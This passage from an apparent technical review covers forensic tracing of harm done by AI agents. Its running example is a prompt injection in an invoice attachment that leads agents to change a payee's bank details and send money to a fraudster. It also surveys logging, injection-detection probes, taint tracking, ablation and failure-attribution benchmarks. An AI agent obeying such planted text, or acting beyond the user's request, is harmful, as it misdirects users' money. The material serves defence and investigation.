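Each missing record leaves at least one innocent or competing explanation that investigators can't rule out. Each row of the following table covers the case where only the record in the first column is missing and no outside party, such as the bank, can supply a copy.

| Missing record | Link left unproved | Explanation that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
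| Attachment as the sub-agent received it | The false number was in the attachment (step 3) | The sub-agent misread or invented the number |
| Sub-agent's full model request | The planted sentence was in the context when the sub-agent wrote its summary (steps 3 to 4) | The scaffolding cut the sentence, and the number came from elsewhere |
| Origin of notes in the sub-agent's memory | The number entered through this attachment and no earlier route (steps 3 to 4) | An older note already contained the same number |
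| Handoff message and its parent link | The main agent received this particular summary (steps 4 to 5) | The number came from another sub-agent or an earlier run |
| Arguments of the tool call at step 5 | The main agent entered the false number | The main agent edited a different field, and someone else changed the account |
| Credential used at step 5 | The main agent made the change | An employee or another program used the same login |
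| Times of the change and the payment | The payment used the changed record (steps 5 to 6) | The payment software had stored the false number before step 5 |
| Approval record | Nobody reviewed the new account | A manager saw the change and accepted it |
| Model and prompt versions | A rerun tests the agent that made the payment | The developer has since changed the agent's behaviour |

Several of these explanations are unlikely, and other records would count against most of them. If the attachment, the summary and the payee record all contain the same long account number, coincidence is very unlikely, even if the sub-agent's request is missing. Missing records cause the most trouble when two are missing together. For example, if an investigator finds the number in both the attachment and an old memory note, but lacks the sub-agent's request and any record of where the note came from, they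 have no good way to tell which of the two was the source.

### The minimum record for one step

There is no agreed minimum. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers by default store complete inputs and outputs for the model and for the other components of the system, together with times and identifiers. Combined with the gaps above, that suggests roughly the following record for each step:

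- identifiers for the run, the step and the agent, and for the step or handoff that started it
- start and end times
- the exact request sent to the model, after any cutting or summarising, with the system prompt and tool definitions
- the full response, including whatever reasoning the provider returned
- the model version served, its settings, and the versions of the prompt and scaffolding
- each tool call as executed, with its arguments, result and errors, and the account it used (but never the password or key)
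- the state of anything the step changed, before and after
- a copy of each outside document as the agent read it, with its address
- each memory note read or written, with the step that first wrote it
- any approval, with the person's identity, the time and what the screen showed

Several of these would be blank for most steps. The list covers only what to save, and proving later that nobody altered the record takes further measures.

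Saving the full request at every step makes an agent's log large because each request repeats the earlier context. If each of n steps adds k tokens, the log holds k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. A run of 50 steps that adds 2,000 tokens per step would produce 2.55 million tokens of log, although only 100,000 of them are new. The log can avoid this repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing, for every step, the pieces that the model received and their order. If the scaffolding shortens a piece, the shortened version is stored as a new piece. Text takes little space in this form, but images and long documents take more, and OpenTelemetry warns that message content can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems.

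Privacy is the harder problem. A complete log of a mail agent's activity contains much of the user's mailbox, including messages from people who never agreed to use an agent, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and showing fuller ones to investigators when a case merits it. They would have developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them. They would also allow longer storage where the risk is higher, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account.

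Standard redaction could destroy evidence here, because blanking out bank account numbers would remove the one detail that connects the attachment to the payment. Replacing each number with a consistent code would hide it from most readers and still show that the same number appears at steps 3, 4, 5 and 6.

The law does not settle the minimum either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* limits this to events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring by the organisations that use it. The article lists specific items to log only for certain biometric systems, and it does not mention prompts, tool calls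 or retrieved documents. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III of the Act) and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products (Annex I), according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

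## How can a harmful action be traced to an instruction in retrieved content?

Suppose the log in the payment case is complete and shows that the sub-agent's model received the planted sentence. That sentence may have caused the harmful action, but agents often read such text and ignore it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 70 times on tasks in which outside text conflicted with the user's instructions. With no defence switched on, the unauthorised outcome they tracked occurred in 17 of those runs.

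Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked 394 steps from 100 runs that contained no injected instruction, and found that 25 of the steps departed from the user's request. So a log can contain a planted instruction and an unrelated harmful action.

To trace a harmful action to an instruction in retrieved content, an investigator has to show that the instruction was in the model's context before the action and made it more likely. The investigator also has to show the chain of recorded steps from the point where the text entered to the harmful tool call.

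*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in Slack AI, the assistant that searches a company's Slack messages. The assistant draws on both public and private channels, so an attacker can steer its output by posting crafted text in a public channel. To blame a particular post for a particular bad answer, an investigator would still need both the list of messages the assistant retrieved for that question and some evidence that the answer would have been different without the post.

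### Finding the exposure

If the log contains every model request and the investigator knows what to look for, they can search the text to check whether the model received the instruction. This is harder when the log is long and the instruction's wording is unknown. A probe may help in that case. It is a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text).

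In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such probes for eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran the models as agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. At each turn they saved the hidden state just before the model produced its first token, and labelled the turn "exposed" if the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. Each probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results.

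They then tested the probes on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from the training data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen exposed turn higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the eight probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test data to pick the best layer of each model.

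A probe needs access to a model's internals, which the providers of closed models do not offer. However, a probe on a separate open model may work instead. When Dong and colleagues ran other models' transcripts through the small open model Qwen3-8B, a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as the probes built for the models that had produced the transcripts.

An investigator can use such a probe to decide where to look first, but it could raise many false alarms. Suppose a probe set to catch nearly every injection also flags 5% of clean tool results. In a history of 9,000 tool calls with a single attack, it would raise about 450. Such a probe also checks only the latest tool result for an injection, so it may not help with a step that acts on something the agent read twenty turns earlier.

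More importantly, the probe detects only exposure to an injection. Dong and colleagues also tested attacks that another model had rewritten repeatedly until they succeeded. The probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.999 on these, so an agent can obey an injection that leaves a clear internal trace. A probe might also fail to detect the sentence in the payment case, because it gives a false account number and contains no command, whereas the training attacks mostly told the agent to do something.

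### Following labels from source to action

Taint tracking, an older technique from software security, marks data when it enters a system and passes the mark to whatever the data affects. In an agent, it is supposed to trace the path from a retrieved instruction to a harmful action.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, with one label for trusted data and another for untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels in FIDES, a Microsoft system that blocks risky tool calls before they happen. Each tool result gets a label on arrival. Combined data takes the more cautious of its sources' labels, so mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. A label can also list everyone who might have written the data, and these lists merge when data is combined.

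Source labels become imprecise once content passes through the model. Nobody can say which parts of the input ended up in the output, so the output inherits the labels of everything the model read. If an agent opened invoices from 20 suppliers before changing a payee, the label on the change would list all 20 senders as well as the user. That label would be correct but nearly useless, because it would show only that each of them could have influenced the change.

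FIDES reduces the mixing by storing untrusted results in named variables. The main model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, and can query a separate model that has no tools to get information about them. An agent built this way produces much more informative labels, but an investigator usually has to work with whatever design the agent already had. The guarantee also covers only the direct movement of data. It excludes indirect flows, such as when a web page leads an agent to call a different tool but none of the page's text appears in the call.

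Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present a tool called NeuroTaint that examines the log after the run and tries to find out which of the possible flows really happened. It first builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and retrieved, including notes from earlier sessions. For each sensitive tool call, it then compares the arguments of the call with every source that could have reached it:

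1. It looks for a unique marker that the logging software added to the source when the agent read it.
2. It looks for shared sequences of characters, and accepts an overlap of 15% of the shorter text.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts, using a model that turns text into lists of numbers.
4. It repeats that comparison piece by piece, in case a short planted passage is buried in a long document.
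5. If all of this fails, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call had the source been replaced with neutral text.

The marker has to be in place before the run, so an investigator who arrives afterwards cannot use it. In the payment case, the investigator can trace the account number instead, because the agents have to copy it exactly for the payment to work.

Most planted content is easier to reword than an account number. The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which involved a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, which is designed for prevention and treats any route from source to call as suspicious, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses occurred because the content no longer resembled its source after repeated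 paraphrasing or a long time in memory. Its false alarms came mostly from calls that only shared a topic with the source or used facts the model already knew.

The fifth check's results call for some caution. It was right in 37 of the 40 cases that depended on it, but it uses a model to predict what an agent would have done, without running the agent to test the prediction. It also replaces only one source at a time, so it can miss a call that either of two sources would have caused on its own.

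### Measuring influence by removing text

Ablation runs something closer to the real experiment. The investigator takes the context recorded at the harmful step, deletes one passage, and measures how much less probable the recorded action becomes. In the notation of Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, slightly simplified, the contribution of a passage X to an action Y is:

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

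P(Y | C) is the probability that the model produces the tool call Y when it receives the full context C. The model can score the tool call already in the log without generating anything new.

In a simpler version of the payment case, the purchasing agent itself reads the attachment and then changes the payee record. The figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Context given to the model | Log-probability of the payee change | Contribution of the missing input | Effect of that input on the probability |
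|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.3 | | |
| Without the company policy | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 times higher |
| Without the user's request | −2.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 times higher |
| Without the planted sentence | −7.1 | 6.8 | about 900 times higher |

The model makes this exact change about 74% of the time with everything present, but less than 0.1% of the time when the planted sentence is removed. This drop is expected, because without that sentence the model would have to invent the fraudster's account number. Removing the policy hardly changes the rate.

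The user's request matters because an agent has little reason to use a supplier's bank details until someone asks it to pay the supplier. The contributions are not shares of a whole, because the request and the planted sentence work together, with the request providing the task and the sentence providing the account number. Although the three contributions add up to 8.6, reporting that the sentence was 79% responsible would be a mistake.

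Kim and colleagues use this measure in CausalArmor to stop attacks as they happen. CausalArmor divides each contribution by the length of the tool call and, by default, raises an alarm if any untrusted passage contributes more than the user's request. The planted sentence would easily trigger the alarm. In the attacks they studied, the user's request often contributed almost nothing, because the injected action was unrelated to the task. When a fraud is attached to a genuine request, as it is here, the request still contributes substantially.

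In the original version of the case, the main agent never saw the attachment, so the investigator would need two ablations. One removes the planted sentence and scores the sub-agent's summary. The other removes the account number from the summary and scores the payee change. Linking the two results is a separate problem, because origin labels tend to disappear when one agent reports to another.

Copies within a single agent's context cause a similar problem. If the agent wrote the account number into its own reasoning and the investigator deletes only the attachment, the number remains in the context and the attachment appears to have contributed almost nothing. Kim and colleagues met this problem in their defence, which cleans injected text. Attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time on average when they also blanked out the agent's later reasoning, compared with 1.75% when they left it in place.

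### When removing one passage is not enough

Deleting passages one at a time fails when either of two passages would have been enough to produce the output, as the fraudster's second email showed. The opposite test is to give the model one passage at a time and see whether it produces the same output. This identifies both passages, but it fails when the model produces the output only if it has two passages together.

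In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", though neither sentence supports the conclusion alone. An attacker can exploit this by splitting an instruction across several documents.

The remedy is to vary many passages at once. According to the TracLLM paper, ContextCite removes random subsets of the passages, records the probability of the output each time, and fits a linear model that gives each passage a weight. The Shapley value, which an earlier section used to divide responsibility for a loss, can also divide responsibility among passages. With 200 passages there are 2^200 combinations, so researchers sample them.

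TracLLM shortens the search by dividing the passages into groups, scoring each group and keeping the few that score highest. It then splits those in half and repeats the process until each group contains one passage. Finding the five most influential of 200 passages takes about six rounds. For each passage, it averages only the largest effects it observes, since a passage that matters in one combination may have no effect in most others. In one test, it found 89% of the planted texts. It was also used to identify joke comments like the one from Reddit that entered the context of Google's AI Overviews and led it to suggest adding glue to pizza sauce.

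Such searches still take more than 100 seconds for each output. AttnTrace avoids most of this computation by using the model's attention weights, which govern how much each input token feeds into each output token. When several passages support the same answer, attention is divided among them, so the method averages scores over random subsets of the passages. On one set of questions, 95% of the passages it picked were planted, and it found 95% of the planted passages. TracLLM scored 80% on both measures, and AttnTrace took only about 10 seconds. However, attention weights do not establish that a passage caused the output, because they do not show what the model would have done without it.

 

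Most of these tests involve a single answer to a question, with planted text that openly pushes towards that answer. A tool call late in an agent's run is harder to trace, and good results on these tests may not carry over to it.

### Closed models and long runs

Ablation requires the probability of the recorded action, which many commercial providers do not reveal. Kim and colleagues therefore score the action with a smaller open model. Earlier research found that contributions measured on models of different sizes correlate strongly (0.94 with a tenfold difference in size), and in their own tests, using stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks. That is good enough for raising an alarm, but in an investigation the result is evidence about how the stand-in responds to the text. It supports a conclusion about the original model only to the extent that the two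 behave alike.

Another way around the problem is to repeat the step and check whether the agent makes the same call. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence called AttriGuard, which reruns the agent with the outside content changed so that it has less power to direct the agent. This requires access to the same model but no probabilities. A later section discusses rerunning whole tasks, which raises further questions.

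The amount of computation depends on how much of the run the investigator tests. One step with 50 passages needs about 52 scorings: one with the full context, one without the user's request, and one with each passage removed in turn. If every step of a 50-step run adds a passage, testing them all takes 1,375 scorings, many of them on long contexts. Testing every pair of passages at the last step alone would add 1,225. It makes sense to start from the harmful call and use the account number, or another traceable detail, to narrow the candidate passages.

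Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction across many passages so that none stands out. They think this is difficult in ordinary language because the decisive part of an instruction tends to be in one place, and they suggest testing groups of passages as a future safeguard.

### Influence is not the same as a lack of authority

Suppose the supplier really had changed banks and the attachment gave its new account number. The ablation figures could be the same. The agent could not have obtained the number without the attachment, so the attachment would still contribute 6.8.

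Ahad and colleagues measured this problem in 24 cases where the user had authorised an action, such as a transfer to Alice. They changed only whether a necessary detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool, and scored each case with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure because the code was not available. Moving the detail to the tool made the authorised action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 points with one scoring model and 1.01 with another. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to Mallory, moved the score by a further 0.53 and 0.46 points.

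The thresholds that avoided every false alarm caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 18 of 48 with the other. Ablation can therefore show that the attachment caused the payee change, but the investigator needs other grounds for saying that the agent should not have acted on the attachment.

### Comparing the actions with the request

AgentTracer looks for those grounds in the user's request. It starts from a harmful tool call that someone has already noticed and works backwards:

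1. It finds the call in the log and takes the stretch between that call and the user request that preceded it. If several calls match, it tries the latest one first.
2. It builds a graph in which the request and the things the agent obtained, such as web pages and files, are points, and successful tool calls are the lines between them. A language model reads the agent's written reasoning to work out which item led to which call.
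3. It turns the request into a list of permitted steps. A prepared knowledge base adds the supporting steps that a task normally needs, so that permission to send a file includes permission to find and read it.
4. It checks the action, the target and the conditions of every call against that list, and marks the calls that do not fit.
5. It follows the marked calls back from the harmful one. If the trail ends at outside content, it reports an injection, the place where the content entered, and the calls in between. If the trail ends anywhere else, it does not blame an injection.

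The written reasoning matters because the steps of an attack don't always share data. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the download page makes the agent register the attacker's access key and, later, clear its working memory. The command to clear the memory has no arguments, so a method that follows shared data cannot connect it to the page.

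AgentTracer was tested on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 from each of two benchmarks, hidden in five months of ordinary agent activity with 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. In an average of 94.17% of cases, it identified the exact log line where the injection entered. It recovered about 90% of the malicious calls, and about 94% of the calls it reported were malicious.

A test on a separate sample of 100 attacks compared it with other methods, including NeuroTaint, the graph-based tracers AgentArmor and AuthGraph, and the coding agent Codex, which was given the logs to investigate.

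| Method | Correct entry point | Malicious calls recovered | Reported calls that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival methods from their published descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. The test also included only successful attacks, and every search began from a call known to be harmful. A real investigator does not know in advance that there was an attack. The closest test of that situation was the set of 100 runs without injections, in which the method wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%).

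AgentTracer also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which may be missing from the log or unreliable. Replacing the graph with a chronological sequence of calls reduced the share of correct entry points from 91% to 74%.

The payment case would be awkward for this method. Its rules allow a document to fill in details if the user has told the agent to act on it. For example, a request to pay the bill in a particular file lets that file supply the payee and the amount. A request to pay Friday's invoices might likewise let the attachment supply the account number. The change to the payee record is more likely to stand out, because the user never asked for it, unless the knowledge base lists updating a payee as a normal part of paying an invoice. Whether AgentTracer traced the loss to the planted sentence could then depend on whether someone had added a rule that new bank details need confirmation.

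## Can the decisive step be found by reading the transcript?

The tracing methods above start from a harmful tool call and look for the outside text that caused it. Often there is no such text, and the investigator has only a failed run and its transcript. The natural approach is to read the transcript and pick the step where the run went wrong. Researchers call this task failure attribution and have turned it into a test, usually with a language model reading the transcript.

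The test needs a set of failed runs in which someone has already marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method picks the marked agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it picks the marked step. If the marked step in the payment case is step 4, the sub-agent's unsourced summary, then a method that picks step 3 has the right agent but the wrong step. The agent is easier to identify because a run has few agents and many steps. With two agents and six steps in the payment case, a random guess would pick the right agent half the time and the right step only 17% of the time.

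### Three ways of asking a model

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When was the first dataset of this kind. It has 126 short logs, averaging about nine steps, and 58 long ones, averaging about 52. According to *AgentDrift* (2026), the labelling took roughly 85 hours of human work, or about 28 minutes per log.

In the original study, the best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. The step accuracy is barely better than chance. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) reports that a randomly chosen step is right in about 11% of the logs overall, with 13.5% for the short logs and 5.2% for the long ones.

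Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model find the decisive step. In "all-at-once", the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step. In "step-by-step", the model sees the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be the error. In "binary search", the model picks the half of the log it thinks contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

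*DeFA* repeated all three on the full dataset with newer models. These are the results with one of them, GLM-5.2, alongside DeFA's own method:

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

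All-at-once is the best of the three older methods at naming the agent, probably because the model can see how the whole run turned out. But it often misses the exact step by one. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found a similar gap in its own tests and suggests that some models give the number of the observation where an error shows up, while the label marks the decision that caused it. Miscounting in a long text could have the same effect. Being off by one step would matter little to an investigator, who would read the neighbouring steps anyway.

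In the step-by-step method, the model judges each step without access to the steps that follow. The search can therefore stop too early, at a harmless oddity or an error that another agent later corrects. The method also performs poorly on long inputs. On 44 failed software-engineering runs, Chen and colleagues measured a step accuracy of 6.8% for step-by-step and 29.6% for all-at-once.

Binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer, because each answer discards half of the remaining steps. A 60-step run takes about six answers. If each were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, the search would end at the correct step 38% of the time (0.85⁶). The first question may well be the hardest, since an early mistake and its visible symptom can fall in different halves.

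### How far later work has moved

Some of the later progress comes from better models. Binary search, unchanged, reached 37.5% with Qwen3.8-Max. DeFA adds structure by having a model first map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then mark suspicious steps and trace their effects before choosing the decisive step. In one log, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent compared it with a second ranking at step 16, and the count of films on both lists given at step 19 was five, when the correct number was six. The retrieved table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA attributed the failure to the comparison at step 16, in agreement with the human label.

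A model trained to find the decisive step can lose most of its accuracy on runs from a different collection. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that represents each step together with the steps around it and the agent that took it. Its step accuracy was 63.3% on runs from the same collection as its training data, but 20.1% on Who&When. It was more useful when its predictions were added to the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, whose step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

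The starting figure in that comparison differs from the 14.7% that *DeFA* got with the same model on the same 184 logs, also using the all-at-once method. Differences in prompts or step numbering might explain the gap, which is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report, so comparing scores across papers is risky.

Current commercial models do fairly well with no special method. Zheng and colleagues asked five of them directly to find the decisive step, using 63 short logs and 28 long ones, judging by the percentages. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short logs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the long logs, at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs but the right step in only 35.7%. There were so few long logs that the two Claude models' step accuracy differs by a single log. *CatchBench* (2026) also gives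 a frontier model the top score for locating errors, but that model is in a band of eight judges with similar scores, tested on 126 cases. Newer models have come out since, so these figures may already be too low.

### SIRCA, stage by stage

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complaint, a clue that real investigators often have. In the paper's example, an agent decides at step 5 to skip the configuration file and assume that a parameter is 40. It reuses the value at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. At step 21 the user objects that the configuration specifies 42. SIRCA works back from the objection in four stages.

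1. **Structuring the log.** Fixed rules turn the log into numbered steps and join each tool call to its result. User messages after the first round become candidates for feedback.
2. **Finding the complaint.** A language model picks out the messages that report an error and records what was wrong and what the user expected. It has to quote the message, and software checks the quotation against the log. If nobody complained, SIRCA writes a substitute from whatever is known about the failure.
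3. **Building a graph.** SIRCA collects earlier steps that share words, numbers or file names with the complaint, and a model adds others from the early, middle and late parts of the run. The model then gives each step a role. Here step 5 is the origin of the error, step 12 passes it on and step 20 displays it. Weighted links show how strongly each step seems to have carried the error to the next.
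4. **Testing repairs on paper.** A model proposes up to four repairs, such as reading the configuration at step 5. SIRCA deletes the repaired steps from the graph, alone and in combination, and measures how much of the path to the complaint disappears. A repair qualifies if it blocks at least 80% of the path strength and the model rates it at least 0.65 out of 1 for resolving the complaint.

The scoring in the third stage is meant to separate the origin of an error from its symptom. In slightly simplified notation, the responsibility of a step is:

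responsibility = evidence × max(origin, 0.05) × path strength

Evidence is 1 if the log supports the model's assessment of the step. Origin measures the extent to which the step introduced the error rather than inherited it. Path strength is the geometric mean of the link weights along the best route from the step to the complaint.

Suppose the links have invented weights of 0.8 from step 5 to step 12, 0.9 from step 12 to step 20, and 1 from step 20 to the complaint. Step 5 then has a path strength of (0.8 × 0.9 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.90, while step 20, which links directly to the complaint, has a path strength of 1. But if step 5 has an origin score of 0.9 and step 20 has an origin score of 0, their responsibilities are 0.81 and 0.05.

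The "intervention" in this procedure changes a graph that a language model helped to draw, and doesn't rerun the agent. If the model misinterpreted a step, the test of the repair contains the same error.

SIRCA found the exact step in 44.4% of Who&When's short logs, about 12 percentage points more than the best rival in the same tests. Its accuracy ranged from 39.7% to 51.6% on the short logs and from 22.4% to 31.0% on the long ones, depending on which of five models read them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five, scored 42.1% on the short logs and 27.6% on the long ones. Zheng and colleagues got 50.8% and 25.0% by asking the same model directly. They used fewer logs, so this does not show that SIRCA makes the model worse, but it is hard to see much benefit from SIRCA when the model is already strong.

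Jiang and colleagues also tested SIRCA on 50 telecommunications runs in which users had actually complained and more than one step could be a root cause. SIRCA found at least one marked cause in 47% of the runs. Only about 20% of the steps it named were marked causes, a slightly lower share than with the simpler methods. A complaint evidently helps to find a cause but does little to rule out steps that aren't causes.

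### What a correct answer may rest on

A method can identify the right step without any analysis of why the failure happened. Cha and colleagues used Who&When's labels to train a simple statistical model on features such as a step's position, length and novelty, without a language model. It found the exact step in 36.5% of the short logs and 24.1% of the long ones. Just choosing the longest step was right in 19.0% of the long logs, the same accuracy that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, achieved by reading them.

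That model was a side test. Their main aim was to predict which steps would matter most in a rerun, without doing the rerun. They compiled 163,815 events from 37 families of runs, computed the effect of removing each event, and trained a model to rank the events by that effect. On families excluded from training, its top five contained 93% of the high-effect events, compared with 45% for a random five. They call the method zero-replay because it needs no reruns after training. But most of the runs were adapted from question-answering and similar datasets, and the replays were deterministic, so real agents may be less predictable. The method seems most useful for deciding which steps to rerun first.

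To explain the low scores, Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, like those used to detect injections, to recognise the marked step from the hidden states of seven small open models. The probes found the exact step in 36.5% to 47.6% of the short logs, depending on the model, while prompting the same models found it in at most 23.8%. On the long logs the probes scored between 17.9% and 28.6%, and for every model they beat the best prompting method.

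They conclude that models have internal information about which step failed but do not include it in their answers. They also connected the parts of a model that attend to the failing step with the parts that write its answer, which raised Qwen 0.5B's score from 23.8% to 38.1% on the short logs.

The probes had a large advantage, though, because they learned from Who&When's labels and the models answering in words did not. Cha and colleagues' simple model had the same advantage and scored in nearly the same range without a language model. Hidden states also contain information about a step's position and length, so the probes may have picked up patterns in those. The study shows that a model's internal state helps predict the label, but it leaves open whether the model had identified why the run failed.

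### What fuller records add

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the log. In the payment case, such a log would omit the attachment that the sub-agent read.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with each agent's full input and the system's configuration. GPT-4o, given tools for opening any step, found the exact decisive step in 17% of the runs when it had only the agents' outputs. With the full record, it found the step in 30% of the runs, and its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 54% to 66%. Most of the improvement in finding the step came from the inputs. Step accuracy fell to 19% when only the inputs were withheld, and to 23% when only the configuration and other background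 were withheld.

These figures are for a reader who also knows the correct answer to the task, or whether the agent's code passed its tests. Without that information, step accuracy fell to 26%. An investigator of a harmful run usually knows the outcome but may have to work out what the agent should have done.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents. Step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came early in the run and 52% when it came late. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until a step that depends on it fails, while a late error tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby.

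### What the labels measure

A low score can also mean that the label is questionable. Experts in a study by In and colleagues often marked different steps, and the researchers argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers included many of the steps that at least one expert had marked. The criticism of single labels is fair, but a test that accepts several steps is easier to pass, so the better results do not show that models can find the one step an investigator needs.

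*Who&When Pro* avoids the disagreement by creating the failures deliberately. It takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step and injects an error there. *Who&When Pro* keeps the result only if the run then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026). The injected step therefore passes a but-for test. The dataset has 12,326 such failures.

Scores on these runs are much higher. With GLM-5.2, plain all-at-once reading found the exact step in 69.7% of 300 text runs, and DeFA found it in 80.3%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Cleaner labels must explain part of the difference. The task is probably also easier, because the injected error is the main thing wrong with an otherwise successful run, while a run that fails on its own may contain several mistakes and some odd but harmless choices.

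The kind of failure matters more for forensic work. TraceElephant and the benchmark by In and colleagues both draw on GAIA and AssistantBench, which test whether agents can find information and answer questions. A failure on these tasks is usually a wrong answer, and the decisive step is a lapse in competence, such as overlooking *Demon Slayer*. The transfer in the payment case involved no such lapse, so a reader looking for clumsy work could miss it. If the summary was well written, the reader could miss step 4 too.

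In September 2026, *AgentDrift* reviewed the existing datasets with step labels and found that they covered procedural failures but did not label prompt injection. It provides labelled runs of hijacked agents, and a dataset from Huawei marks the root cause in 1,351 runs, many of them attacks. Until methods have been tested widely on such runs, a score on Who&When is weak evidence of how well they would find the decisive step in a fraud.

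### What a score means for a 60-step run

Suppose a method identifies the decisive step in 35% of 60-step runs, which is near the top of current results for long logs. A random choice would be right 1.7% of the time, so the method's choice is a good place to start reading, but it is still wrong in about two runs out of three. At the original study's accuracy of 14.2%, it would be wrong in about six out of seven.

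Reading a few steps on either side of the named step helps, though less than you would expect from the published figures. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the label in 71.7% of all Who&When logs, but most of those logs are short. In a nine-step log, a method that always named the middle step would be within three steps of the label whenever the label was any of steps 2 through 8. SIRCA's results on the long logs are a better guide for a 60-step run. Its answer was within one step of the label in 28% to 41% of those logs, depending on the model.

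The average also does not show how accuracy varies with the position of the mistake. In a run from a system like Magentic-One, the chance of finding the decisive step could be closer to 8% for an early mistake and 52% for a late one, and the investigator does not know beforehand which kind they have. When a method identifies a late step, it therefore makes sense to check where that step got its information. In the payment case, a method that identified the transfer at step 6 would have found only the symptom, but the investigator could trace the account number back to the attachment.

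## Can rerunning the agent show which step mattered?

An investigator who suspects a step after reading the transcript can test that suspicion with a counterfactual rerun, which returns the agent to its state just before the step, changes one thing, and lets it continue. The ablation described earlier scores one action the model has already taken, whereas in a rerun the model chooses every later action afresh, so the result shows whether the harm would still tend to follow.

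The experiment goes as follows:

1. Restore the state before the chosen step, including the agent's context and any files, mailboxes and databases it could reach.
2. Change one thing, such as a sentence in an attachment or the agent's own action.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat this many times, and do the same number of reruns without the change.
5. Compare how often the harm occurs in the two sets.

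Even an unchanged rerun can end differently from the original run. The reruns therefore estimate how much the change alters the odds of harm from that point on.

### Why the comparison needs unchanged reruns

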